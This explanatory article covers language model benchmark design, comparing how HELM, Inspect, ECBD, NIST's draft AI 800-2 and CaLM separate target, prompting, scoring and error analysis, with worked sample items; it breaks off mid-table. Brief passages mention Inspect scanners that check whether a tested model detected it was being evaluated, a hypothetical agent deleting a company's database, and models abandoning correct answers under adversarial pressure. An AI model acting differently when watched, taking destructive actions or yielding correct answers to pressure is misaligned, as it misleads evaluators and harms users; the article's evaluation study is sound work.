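# Designing language model benchmarks in four separate parts: target, elicitation, scoring and error analysis

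## What a benchmark is and the four choices behind a score

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for turning the responses into a score. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, companies quote the scores when they release a product, and policymakers treat them as evidence of what the technology can do. The score, usually a single percentage, depends on the model and on decisions by the people who built and ran the test. Some of those decisions can change the same model's score by tens of points.

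*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes language models as machine learning systems that developers optimise to predict the next word in a sequence. A model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it one word or part of a word at a time, predicting each from all the text so far. Large language models are called large because they have many parameters, the values that a model learns in training. The biggest have billions, possibly trillions.

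Because a language model outputs running text, someone has to decide which part of it counts as the answer. A model may give the result 18 as "18", as "She has 18 apples left", or as a page of working with the number somewhere in the middle. The text can also differ from one run to the next. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, some variation remains even at the setting that should make the model always pick its most likely word.

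Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and most items have a reference answer, the one that the benchmark's makers hold to be correct. Software sends each item to the model inside a prompt, collects the response, looks for an answer in it, compares that answer with the reference and adds up the results. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write this chain as a set of nested functions:

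score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the set of items, P builds a prompt around each item, and I is the process by which the model m generates its responses. E extracts and grades the answers, and A combines the grades into one figure. Each function takes the output of the one inside it. A score therefore depends on the whole chain as well as the model, so two laboratories that use the same items with different prompts or graders have run different tests.

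### The four questions

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) divides the decisions behind a score into four questions: what to evaluate, how to obtain the results, how to measure them, and how to analyse the bad ones. Its benchmark, CaLM, tests reasoning about cause and effect, but the questions fit any subject. The first three closely follow a scheme that Stanford's HELM benchmark used in 2022.

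Choosing a target means choosing the ability or behaviour to evaluate and the tasks that stand for it. Benchmark makers cannot observe "mathematical reasoning" directly, so they measure something they can, such as answers to school word problems, and hope that it is a good stand-in. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability in question. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have the same difficulty measuring personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity.

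A benchmark score is often affected by a confounder, something other than the target that raises or lowers the score. For example, a word problem meant to test arithmetic also tests reading, so a model may fail because it misreads the problem. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close copies in a model's training data, can raise the score because the model can reproduce an answer without working it out. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

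Elicitation is how an evaluator gets a model to show the ability being tested. (HELM and CaLM call it "adaptation".) Prompting takes the fewest resources. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question. The evaluator may also ask for a chain of thought, reasoning steps that the model writes before its final answer, though many recent models produce these without being asked. Fine-tuning takes more resources because it changes the model's parameters through further training, in this case on examples of the task. For long jobs such as repairing software, evaluators put the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.

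Elicitation involves a trade-off between giving every model the same prompts, which looks fair, and giving each model prompts that suit it. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and NAAIMES points out that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. It recommends always grading all models the same way and letting the purpose of the test decide how similar the prompts should be.

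The scoring metric is the rule that turns outputs into a number. The most common is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer after some simple clean-up. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact match takes little computation and always gives the same answer the same grade, but it is of little use for essays or advice, where many different answers are good. Evaluators can grade those with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, usually against a written list of criteria. At least 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks used one. Judge models also make mistakes, so NAAIMES recommend checking a sample of their grades against human ones.

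Error analysis means sorting failures by kind and cause, including failures that the benchmark itself causes. It comes last and is easy to skip because the score already exists by then. But it is also the step most likely to reveal a confounder. If most failures have little to do with the target, the score is measuring something else.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 word problems to find out how well a model handles everyday arithmetic. (The example and all its numbers are invented.) One item reads, "A bakery fills 25 trays with 50 rolls each. How many rolls is that?" The reference answer is 1250. The prompt is zero-shot and instructs the model to end with a line containing only the number. A small program then compares the last line of each response with the reference answer by exact match.

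The program accepts 62 answers. Another 14 are right but in the wrong format. Some have "1250 rolls" or "twelve hundred and fifty" on the last line, and others give the number a sentence earlier and end with a friendly remark. The remaining 24 are wrong.

Under the evaluator's rule, the 100 responses score 62. Under a more lenient rule, which accepts the right number in any form, the same responses score 76. If the program discards the 14 responses it cannot read instead of marking them wrong, the score is 62 out of 86, or about 72.

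The 14-point gap between the strict and lenient scores is not due to chance, and it would remain with 10,000 items if the model kept answering in the same way. A larger benchmark would reduce the sampling uncertainty, which for a score of 62 on 100 items is roughly nine or ten points either way, because another 100 problems of the same sort might have been a little easier or harder.

The right score depends on the target. If the evaluator wants to measure arithmetic, format is a confounder and 76 is the better figure. If the answers will go straight into accounting software that accepts only digits, 62 is closer to what a customer would experience. Strictness can be a deliberate policy. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an evaluation that marks unreadable answers as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. Berriche and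 colleagues, however, graded by meaning because they checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that none set out to test format. Both decisions seem defensible, provided that the evaluator makes them on purpose and reports them.

The evaluator in the example may not know that there is a decision to make. The program outputs "62 correct, 38 incorrect", but 14 of the 38 failures are correct sums. An evaluator who doesn't read the failures won't discover this, and will naturally conclude that the model gets more than a third of simple sums wrong. Those 14 failures should be fixed by changing the prompt or the program, because more training in arithmetic wouldn't help with them.

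So the evaluator tries a new prompt, "Reply with the number only." Every answer now comes in the right format, but the model no longer writes out its working and gets five more problems wrong, which leaves 71 right.

| Scoring rule | First prompt | New prompt | Effect of the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (exact match on the last line) | 62 | 71 | +9 |
| Lenient (right number in any form) | 76 | 71 | −5 |

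An evaluator using the strict rule would conclude that the new prompt is better, and a colleague using the lenient rule would conclude the opposite, even though both had calculated their scores correctly.

### How large the effect is in practice

Real differences can be much larger than fourteen points. In an audit of ten models by Berriche and colleagues, a small cybersecurity model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on one benchmark under exact match, but 80.0% on the same outputs under a rule that needs only the beginning of the response to match. Discarding unreadable answers can change a score just as much. On another task, Google's Gemma-4 produced two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. It scored 100% excluding the other 998, but counting all 1,000 gives 0.2%.

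These are extreme results from one field, and the effect is much smaller for most models on most benchmarks. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern-matching program failed to read an answer from multiple-choice responses. On a set of easy science questions, it failed on 98.7% of items for the EuroLLM model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.0% for the version with 9 billion. The unreadable answers may have been wrong anyway, and the small model may well be worse at science, but comparing the two under a strict rule would mostly measure whether they can write an answer line in the required format.

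Simple differences in format can cause a scoring program to misread an answer. Many German writers put a full stop where English has a comma, so that 1.250 means one thousand two hundred and fifty. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a scoring program for translated maths problems that treats the full stop as a decimal point in every language, so it reads the bakery's 1.250 rolls as one and a quarter. Other programs try several patterns in turn. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes one for school maths problems that looks first for a number after a row of hash signs, then for a number in a box, then for the words "the answer is", and finally takes the last number in the text. It fails to extract an answer from fewer than one response in a thousand, but the last step can pick the wrong number because the final number in a response is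 not always the answer.

The same problem affects the strongest current models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages. The grading program compared answers with the references line by line, so a model could lose marks for correct work because of a stray label or a missing line. When the researchers cleaned up the answers before grading, Claude Opus 4.8's exact-match score rose from 52.8 to 68.1. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 37.3 to 45.0 and overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were already clean and whose score stayed at 43.1.

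### Why separate the choices, and a doubt

Keeping the four choices apart matters mainly because it lets an evaluator trace a change in the score to one cause. This is easiest with scoring. An evaluator who has kept the model's responses can grade them again with a second rule, and any difference in the score must come from the rule. Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring. Changes to the prompt are harder to study because the model must produce new responses, which may differ from the old ones in several ways at once. In the bakery example, the new prompt changed both the format and the arithmetic.

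Separate parts are also easier to replace. When a set of items reaches saturation, its makers can write harder ones and keep the prompts and the grading. They can also use a better judge model to regrade old responses when one becomes available. NAAIMES accordingly advises evaluators to build their software from distinct, interchangeable modules. Such advice is fairly new. In January 2026, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

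The four parts may not be independent enough for this approach to work. In the table above, the effect of the prompt is +9 or −5, depending on the scoring rule. Something similar happened in the linguistics contest, which was also open to outside teams with small models and a 30-minute limit. Chain of thought lowered scores on average for the 33 teams that tried it, and none of the top six kept it. Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning using up time and making the answers harder for a program to find. The second reason concerns scoring as much as elicitation, and the contest results alone cannot show how much of the loss a better answer-extraction program would have prevented.

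Berriche and colleagues met the same difficulty in classifying their findings. On one task, the grading program read only the last line of each response, so a model could name the right attack techniques in its reasoning and get no credit. Scores differed by up to 40 points between zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. The researchers classified this as prompt sensitivity because each prompt had produced new responses, although a program that read the whole response might have removed part of the difference. An evaluator can settle the four choices one at a time if such interactions are rare, but if they are common, every change to one part requires rechecking the others, and it becomes much harder to defend the claim that a difference in scores has a single cause.

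## HELM and Inspect, which separate the task, the prompting and the metric

By 2022 companies and universities had released dozens of large language models, but their published scores were hard to compare. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test in common. Even when two models took the same test, they often took it in different ways. HellaSwag, for example, asks a model to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a short description. Some published scores, such as T5's, came after fine-tuning, while others, such as the one for OpenAI's davinci, came from prompting alone. A reader comparing the two couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to the extra training. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) give these examples in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, but they don't criticize the earlier work, since few-shot prompting was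 not yet common when T5 appeared.

HELM tests many models on the same tasks under the same conditions. The project took a team of 50 people a year, according to Bommasani, Liang and Lee's short summary, *Language Models are Changing AI*.

### Scenario, adaptation and metric

An evaluator who runs a test in HELM has to specify a scenario, an adaptation and a metric, as well as the model. The scenario is what people want the model to do, such as answering questions about a story. Adaptation is HELM's word for elicitation.

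In HELM's software, a scenario is a list of inputs, each with one or more reference texts marked as correct or incorrect. Adaptation turns a general model into a system that can respond to those inputs. Fine-tuning would count as adaptation, but HELM uses only prompting. It treats the model as a black box that takes a prompt and some settings and returns text, along with the probability the model gave each token. HELM can therefore test models that a company offers only through a paid interface. The software then calculates the metrics from the text and the probabilities.

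Each scenario combines a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers the kind of text, when it was written, and who wrote it or is its subject. The paper's examples include answering questions in English about clinical notes that doctors write today, and detecting toxic language in Arabic tweets from Egypt.

HELM's upper level is an abstract taxonomy of the scenarios and metrics that someone might want, and its lower level is the much smaller set that the team built. Liang and colleagues took the taxonomy's tasks from the research areas listed by a leading conference on language processing. They then dropped tasks that an English text-only model can't do and tasks that ordinary users never encounter, such as parsing grammar. They covered the six remaining kinds of task with 16 "core" scenarios, mostly existing datasets.

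| Task | Core scenarios | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without a supporting text), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | 9 |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (two versions) | 2 |
| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | 2 |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | 1 |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | 1 |
| Other text classification | RAFT | 1 |

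Starting from a map lets readers see what is missing. Earlier collections only listed their datasets, whereas Liang and colleagues could point to gaps, such as languages other than English and text by elderly people. They also admit that they tried to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately, without testing every combination. A model could therefore be good at detecting toxic language in general but bad at it in text by a marginalised group, and HELM might not reveal this. Nine of the 16 scenarios in the table are question answering, so a simple average over all 16 would mostly reflect that skill.

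### Seven kinds of metric

Most benchmarks in 2022 reported accuracy and little else. HELM has seven categories of metric. To choose them, the team listed the qualities discussed at AI conferences and kept those that an outsider can measure. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, or the nearest equivalent for tasks such as summarising. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match its results. If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 sentences as toxic with a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. For robustness and fairness, the team alters the inputs, for example by adding typing errors or changing the dialect, and counts the worst result across the versions. The other categories are social bias, the toxicity of the model's own text, and efficiency.

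HELM's 16 scenarios and seven categories of metric make 112 pairs, and the team measured 98 of them (87.5%). Eight of the 14 gaps are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice tests. These measurements would make no sense, because a model that writes no text of its own can't write anything toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarisation datasets. The researchers doubted, for instance, that altering the input would give a valid measure of robustness for long texts.

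Measuring several qualities on the same task can reveal weaknesses that accuracy alone does not. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, a Microsoft and NVIDIA model called TNLG v2 was the third most accurate, at 72.6%. Its score fell to 38.9% when the researchers made small changes to the inputs. HELM's three parts are not entirely separate, however. Robustness counts as a metric, but an evaluator can't calculate it by re-scoring old responses and has to run the model again on changed inputs.

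### One prompt for thirty models

HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Besides the core scenarios, the team built 26 more for particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation. They made 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. The models processed about 12 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The commercial models cost $38,001 in fees, and the open ones took about 19,500 hours of computing on graphics chips.

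Before HELM, the average model had published results on 17.9% of the core scenarios. HELM raised this to 96.0%, and technical problems account for the rest. Comparability probably improved by more than the difference between these figures, because the 17.9% includes results obtained in any way, with or without fine-tuning, while the 96.0% were all obtained under the same conditions. Developers have long since replaced all 30 models, so the scores are out of date.

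The main condition was that every model received the same prompt for a given dataset, with simple instructions and five worked examples. If each model had come with its own carefully tuned prompt, Liang and colleagues would also have been comparing the skill of the people who wrote the prompts. They kept the prompts plain because they hoped to encourage developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language and don't need "model-specific incantations".

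HELM acknowledges that a model that does badly with its prompt may do well with another. Chain of thought, already known at the time, would certainly have raised some scores and might have changed the findings. HELM's scores therefore measure 30 models under one reasonable condition and don't show what any of them could do at its best.

### How much the prompt mattered

HELM's experiments suggest that prompting has a large effect on scores. HELM varied the prompt format, the choice of worked examples and the number of examples, and found that every model was sensitive to all three. The same model's accuracy on the same scenario could range from 30% to 80%, a gap as wide as the one between a poor model and a good one.

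The format of multiple-choice questions had a similarly large effect. Suppose a HellaSwag question describes a woman lathering a dog with shampoo, and in one of the four possible endings she rinses it off. In what HELM calls the joint method, the model sees all four endings labelled with letters and is asked for a letter. In the separate method, the model receives the description with one ending at a time, and the software compares the model's probabilities to pick an ending. Meta's OPT, which has 175 billion parameters, scored 79.1% with the separate method, among the best results in the study, but only 30.2% with the joint method, when guessing would give 25%.

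The prompts in this comparison differed in more than layout. The joint prompt contained five worked examples and the separate prompts contained none, so the 49-point gap has at least two possible causes. The scoring also differed, since the software read a letter from the answer to the joint prompt but compared probabilities across the separate prompts. HELM classifies the whole difference as adaptation, though part of it could just as well be classified as part of the metric.

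The best method also varied between models on the same scenario, so there was no neutral choice. Liang and colleagues call this a "fundamental challenge" for fair standardisation. Bommasani and colleagues draw a more confident conclusion from the same results. They argue that prompting has such a large effect that evaluators need to hold it constant to attribute a difference in scores to the models.

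That argument seems only half right. Using the same prompt for both models rules out the possibility that one had a better prompt writer, but the prompt may still happen to suit one model better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 70 with one prompt and 60 with another, while model B scores 65 and 80. An evaluator who gives both models the first prompt will rank A higher. With the second prompt, or with each model's best prompt, B ranks higher.

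A company with thousands of existing prompts may want a model that works with them unchanged, and a fixed prompt is a fair test of that. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs a prompt that suits the model, because a low score with an unsuitable prompt would be falsely reassuring.

An evaluator looking for each model's best prompt may try harder with a favourite model, or may tune a prompt on the test questions until it works only on those. NAAIMES warns that elicitation can overfit in this way, and asks evaluators to record each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A possible compromise is to fix the procedure instead of the prompt. Evaluators could make the same number of attempts to improve the prompt for each model, using practice questions that don't count towards the score. This would take more work than HELM's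 approach, but it would come closer to being fair and to showing what each model can do.

In HELM's summarization results, which method did better depended on the metric. Models fine-tuned on the two news datasets did well under ROUGE-L, an automatic metric that measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. Human judges preferred summaries from models given only a few-shot prompt, and also rated those summaries above the reference summaries. The fine-tuned models had presumably learned to imitate mediocre summaries, and ROUGE-L gave them higher scores for it.

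### The same split in software

HELM is also a software package, which later teams used to test models on medical knowledge, images and audio. According to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, it entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, which usually means that developers fix faults but add little.

*Inspect*, free software for running evaluations, uses a similar division. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. It includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, each with a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of inputs and reference answers (which Inspect confusingly calls "targets"). The solver produces an answer to each input, whether by sending it straight to the model or by running an agent with tools for many turns. The scorer grades the answer.

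An example from the UK AI Security Institute is based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The answer is the pantry, since she moved it herself. The solver in this example has several steps. It asks the model to reason before answering, collects the answer, and then has the model criticise and revise it. An evaluator who wants to know whether all this helps can replace it with Inspect's simplest solver, `generate()`, which just sends the question to the model and collects the response. Only one of the three parts changes:

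| Part | Original version | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Sally-Anne stories with reference answers | Same |
| Solver | Reason, answer, criticise and revise | Answer only |
| Scorer | Judge model compares the answer with the reference | Same |

The items and the grading rule stay the same, so any difference in the score beyond chance comes from the solver or from how the grader handles its output. Inspect also lets the evaluator replace the solver when starting the run, without editing the file. A complete coding agent such as Claude Code can also serve as the solver, so the evaluator can easily test one set of items with several scaffolds.

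Swapping the solver can break the scoring, because the solver and scorer have to use the same answer format even though the code keeps them separate. In a maths example from the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial, the solver prompts the model to finish with a line beginning "ANSWER:", and the scorer marks the response wrong if it can't find that line. If an evaluator replaced this solver with a plain `generate()`, the score would probably collapse, even if the model solved just as many problems.

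Changing the model can also change the scoring rule. With the scorer in the Sally-Anne example, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names a different grader, so someone who runs two models with this default also uses two different graders. Inspect lets the evaluator choose one grader for every run, but the evaluator has to know that this is necessary.

A solver can also affect the target. Another of the tutorial's examples asks for the capital of Australia and lets the model request a hint, which is that the city isn't Sydney or Melbourne and starts with C. A model that answers "Canberra" after the hint has shown less knowledge than one that answers without it, but both receive full marks.

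### Criticism from educational testing

HELM and Inspect divide an evaluation into parts, but this doesn't guarantee that the parts are well chosen. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *ECBD* (Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design), using a framework adapted from the design of school and university tests. The framework treats a benchmark as a way to gather evidence about an ability, much as an exam gathers evidence about a student's reading comprehension.

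The framework has five modules:

- **Capability:** the abilities that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Content:** the pool of available items.
- **Adaptation:** the way the evaluator prepares each model and presents the items to it.
- **Assembly:** the selection of items from the pool, and whether there are enough of them.
- **Evidence:** the rules for grading each response and combining the grades.

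The benchmark's designers should first state who will use the results and for what. Then, in each module, they have to describe their choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence.

Liu and colleagues applied the framework to HELM and two older benchmarks, BoolQ and SuperGLUE, and found much more description than justification. HELM's paper lets readers decide how to use the scores, which makes it hard to judge whether the scores are fit for their purpose. HELM uses at most 1,000 items from each dataset, but Liu and colleagues found no account of how the team picked them. The paper often defends its metrics by calling them standard or default.

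Their more basic objection is to HELM's idea of accuracy. Liang and colleagues use the word as an umbrella term for whatever accuracy-like metric is usual for a task, such as exact match for classification or word overlap for question answering. But if accuracy simply means the output of the usual metric, the ability and its measure are the same thing, and nobody can ask whether the metric measures accuracy well.

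HELM, for example, reuses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, to measure social bias, among other things. The bias metric counts words in a model's output that are linked to different groups, such as Hispanic surnames, and compares the counts with an equal split. Answers to yes-or-no questions seem unlikely to contain many surnames, and Liu and colleagues found no stated reason for choosing BoolQ or for treating an equal split as unbiased.

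Some of this criticism is a little harsh. Liu and colleagues read only the paper that introduced each benchmark, not the websites or code. Liang and colleagues do say that fairness and similar ideas are contested and can be measured in many ways. HELM was also the only one of the three benchmarks with instructions for adapting the models. Users of BoolQ and SuperGLUE decide this for themselves, which can lead to the same confusion as with the old HellaSwag scores.

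ECBD improves on HELM in how it treats fairness, bias and toxicity. HELM lists them as metrics, alongside efficiency and exact match, whereas ECBD treats them as capabilities and puts the rule for measuring them in the evidence module. Benchmark designers can then replace a poor measure without changing the target. But the five modules require a lot of work. The worksheet has 20 questions, and Liu and colleagues concede that gathering the evidence could be expensive and that some people may treat the framework as a checklist.

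### NIST's draft and the place of error analysis

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, published in January 2026, divides evaluation into three stages. Evaluators first define their objectives and select benchmarks, then implement and run the evaluation, and finally analyse and report the results. Elicitation and scoring fall mainly in the second stage. This order probably suits the intended readers, technical staff who mostly run benchmarks that other people have built. It is less helpful for tracing a surprising score to its cause, because prompts and grading rules are grouped under one heading.

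The draft was open for comments until 31 March 2026. NAAIMES, which based much of its own guidance on the draft, still linked to it in July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The schemes differ most in their treatment of error analysis:

| Scheme | Target | Elicitation | Scoring | Error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Scenario, partly metric | Adaptation | Metric | No separate part |
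| Inspect | Dataset | Solver | Scorer | Separate tools, after the run |
| ECBD | Capability, content, assembly | Adaptation | Evidence | No separate module |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 2 | Divided between stages 2 and 3 |

HELM's team published every prompt and response, and the software includes a page for browsing them. Anyone can study the failures, but the scheme doesn't require it. The closest equivalent in ECBD is the requirement for evidence that the items work. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier study of tests for stereotyping, which found items that were just true statements, such as one about Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A model that prefers such a sentence hasn't shown any prejudice. This kind of check finds faults in the benchmark but doesn't explain why a model fails on a good item.

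Inspect's scanners read the records of a finished run. A scanner can use a language model to check every record for the same thing, such as whether the model under test refused to help. This helps separate refusals from failed attempts, which may both score zero but call for different remedies. Scanners can also look for signs that the model detected it was being tested or that the test environment was set up incorrectly. They are optional, so a task can produce a score without them.

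Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) refers to two places where the draft deals with errors. The second stage ends with debugging, the search for faults in the evaluation itself. In the third stage, the draft encourages evaluators to publish transcripts and results for individual items. The Princeton researchers approve of both but want more attention to how serious a failure is. An ordinary accuracy score treats an agent that returns a correct result in the wrong format the same as one that deletes a company's database.

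They support this with tests of 14 models. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, they checked the transcripts against rules such as charging the right amount. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, which the final scores would not have shown. They also found mistakes in the benchmark's grading. An agent that was sure of a correct answer looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong, and once the researchers removed the faulty items, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. A model's errors and a benchmark's errors can look the same in the scores, which is a good reason to make error analysis a separate part, as CaLM does.

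## CaLM's targets and prompts

Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, three Chinese universities and the company SenseTime released CaLM in May 2024 and used it to test how well 28 language models reason about cause and effect. Its four modules are the causal target, adaptation, metric and error. The team selected 92 targets, nine prompts, seven metrics and 12 types of error from a broad taxonomy like HELM's. The full evaluation took almost 39 million queries. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers had previously tested a typical model on only about 10% of these causal tasks, usually with a single prompt.

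### How a target is built up

A target in CaLM combines a causal task, a text mode and a language. The task combines a rung of the "ladder of causation", a scenario and a domain.

The ladder, from *The Book of Why* (2018) by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, ranks causal questions by how much understanding they require. CaLM adds causal discovery below the original three rungs.

| Rung | Example | Scenarios in CaLM |
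|---|---|---|
| 0. Discovery | Does daily revision affect exam marks at all? | 4 |
| 1. Association | Do students who revise daily get better marks than other students? | 2 |
| 2. Intervention | If a student starts revising daily, will their marks improve? | 7 |
| 3. Counterfactuals | A student went to a party instead of revising, and failed. Would they have passed if they had revised? | 8 |

Association and intervention are easy to confuse. Students who revise daily may get better marks because they are keener in general, in which case making a reluctant student revise might not help much. Pearl writes association as P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be true, and intervention as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X true. A counterfactual question goes further because it concerns a case whose outcome is already known.

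A scenario is a particular kind of question on one rung, such as working out the average effect of a treatment. The domain is the dataset and the type of answer (yes or no, a choice from a list, a probability or a free explanation). The text mode can be Natural (ordinary language), Symbolic (statements such as "A causes B") or Mathematical (questions that require a calculation). The 21 scenarios give 46 tasks. Each task has only one text mode but exists in both English and Chinese, which makes 92 targets.

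The 92 targets contain 126,334 items: 43,134 Natural, 38,400 Symbolic and 44,800 Mathematical. Chen and colleagues made about 90% of these, counting their 13,567 Chinese translations of existing English items. The rest come from public datasets, including CLadder, a 2023 benchmark whose design CaLM partly follows.

Building targets from parts makes some comparisons easy. The same tasks exist in both languages, for example, and the models did better in English in almost 90% of the scenarios. The modes are harder to compare because most Symbolic scenarios have no version in ordinary language, so a low Symbolic score could be due to the symbols or to the questions.

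### How the items are made

A program generates most of the new items in four steps:

1. **Draw a graph.** Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. The program numbers the nodes and allows arrows only from lower to higher numbers, so that nothing can cause itself in a loop. With N nodes there are 2^(N(N−1)/2) possible graphs, or 64 for four nodes and about 35 trillion for ten. The program works through all the possibilities for up to six nodes, dropping duplicates and graphs that fall into separate pieces, and samples at random for larger graphs.
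2. **Name the nodes.** In "real" items, a language model supplies names that make sense together. "Random" items have real names but arbitrary connections, such as a person's appearance affecting air pressure. "Fake" items use meaningless strings such as "mktt".
3. **Simulate data.** Every variable is either 0 or 1, and its probability of being 1 depends on the variables that affect it.
4. **Write the question and answer.** The program estimates the necessary probabilities from the simulated data, inserts them in a question template and calculates the answer.

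Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, reused this method to make training questions, and give the rule for the third step:

P(X = 1) = sigmoid(b + w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the values of the variables that affect X, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The program picks b and the weights w at random, but gives each weight the right sign. If exercise is supposed to improve fitness, for instance, its weight is positive.

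The three kinds of name help to separate reasoning from general knowledge. A model may have learned in training that exercise improves fitness, so it can answer without using the data in the question, but it can't have learned anything about mktt. If it scores much higher on real items than on fake ones, it is probably relying on what it learned in training.

Symbolic items are simpler because they need only the graph. A typical question is which variables an analyst must take into account to measure the effect of D on E, given a list of the arrows between letters.

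### A worked item

One of the items in CaLM's paper has four variables. The hours that a student studies for an exam (A) affect the exam score (B) and the amount of sleep the night before (C). The exam score and the sleep both affect overall performance in the course (D). The question is whether excellent performance becomes more likely if the student doesn't get enough sleep. The item provides these probabilities (apart from the differences in the last column):

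| Hours studied | Share of students | Excellent without enough sleep | Excellent with enough sleep | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.6782 | 0.5544 | 0.9356 | −0.3812 |
| Many | 0.3218 | 0.6374 | 0.9568 | −0.3194 |

The average treatment effect here is the difference between what would happen if nobody slept enough and what would happen if everybody did. Comparing all the tired students with all the rested ones could give the wrong answer, because studying affects both sleep and performance, and the two groups may have studied for different lengths of time. The solution is to compare students who studied for a similar time, and then average the differences according to the size of each group:

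effect = P(D = 1 | do(C = 0)) − P(D = 1 | do(C = 1))

= 0.6782 × (0.5544 − 0.9356) + 0.3218 × (0.6374 − 0.9568)

= −0.2585 − 0.1028

= −0.3613

Too little sleep lowers the chance of excellent performance by about 36 percentage points, so the answer is "no". The model has to give both the word and the number. CaLM treats these as separate tasks, with the word in Natural mode and the number in Mathematical mode.

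The number is a much better test of causal reasoning than the yes-or-no answer. Sleep helps both groups, so a model can arrive at "no" just by comparing 0.5544 with 0.9356, without using the graph or the other four numbers. Subtracting the second number from the first gives −0.3812 for the size of the effect, but the correct answer is −0.3613. Random guessing will also get about half of yes-or-no questions right, but is very unlikely to produce the correct number.

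Some of the number questions are less demanding. In one, exercise affects fitness and no other variable affects both, so the answer is one probability minus another.

### Nine prompts

CaLM's taxonomy of adaptation includes prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, but the team tested only prompting. The nine prompts are:

| Prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing beyond the question and the form of the answer |
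| Zero-shot description | A description of the task |
| One-shot | One solved example |
| Three-shot | Three solved examples |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | A request to reason step by step |
| Hand-written reasoning | Solved examples with reasoning steps written by people |
| Explicit function | A statement of the job the model has to do |
| Adversarial doubt | A challenge that casts doubt on the model's answer |
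| Adversarial ignore | A challenge that tries to make the model abandon its answer |

The zero-shot description is a useful control because few-shot prompts often explain the task before giving examples. Comparing such a prompt with the basic prompt measures the combined effect of the explanation and the examples. Suppose a model scores 40 with the basic prompt, 41 with the description and 55 with three examples. The description accounts for one point of the improvement and the examples for about 14.

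The comparison between hand-written reasoning and a zero-shot chain of thought is harder to interpret, because the hand-written prompt supplies solved examples as well as reasoning steps. Solved examples also show the model how to format its answer, which Chen and colleagues think is partly why the three-shot prompt worked well. A prompt with examples in the right format but from an unrelated task would have helped to separate the effect of the format from that of the reasoning, but CaLM doesn't include one.

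The adversarial prompts test whether a model sticks to its answer under pressure, so they have as much to do with scoring as with elicitation. Under these prompts, the models abandoned correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones.

### What the prompts did in 2024

The 28 models ranged from an OpenAI model with 0.35 billion parameters to GPT-4 and Claude 2. They are all out of date, but the effects of the prompts varied in ways that testing only one prompt would have hidden. The table shows GPT-4's results in four scenarios, along with the prompt that improved most on the basic prompt across all the models.

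| Scenario | GPT-4, average over prompts | GPT-4, best prompt | Largest average gain, all models |
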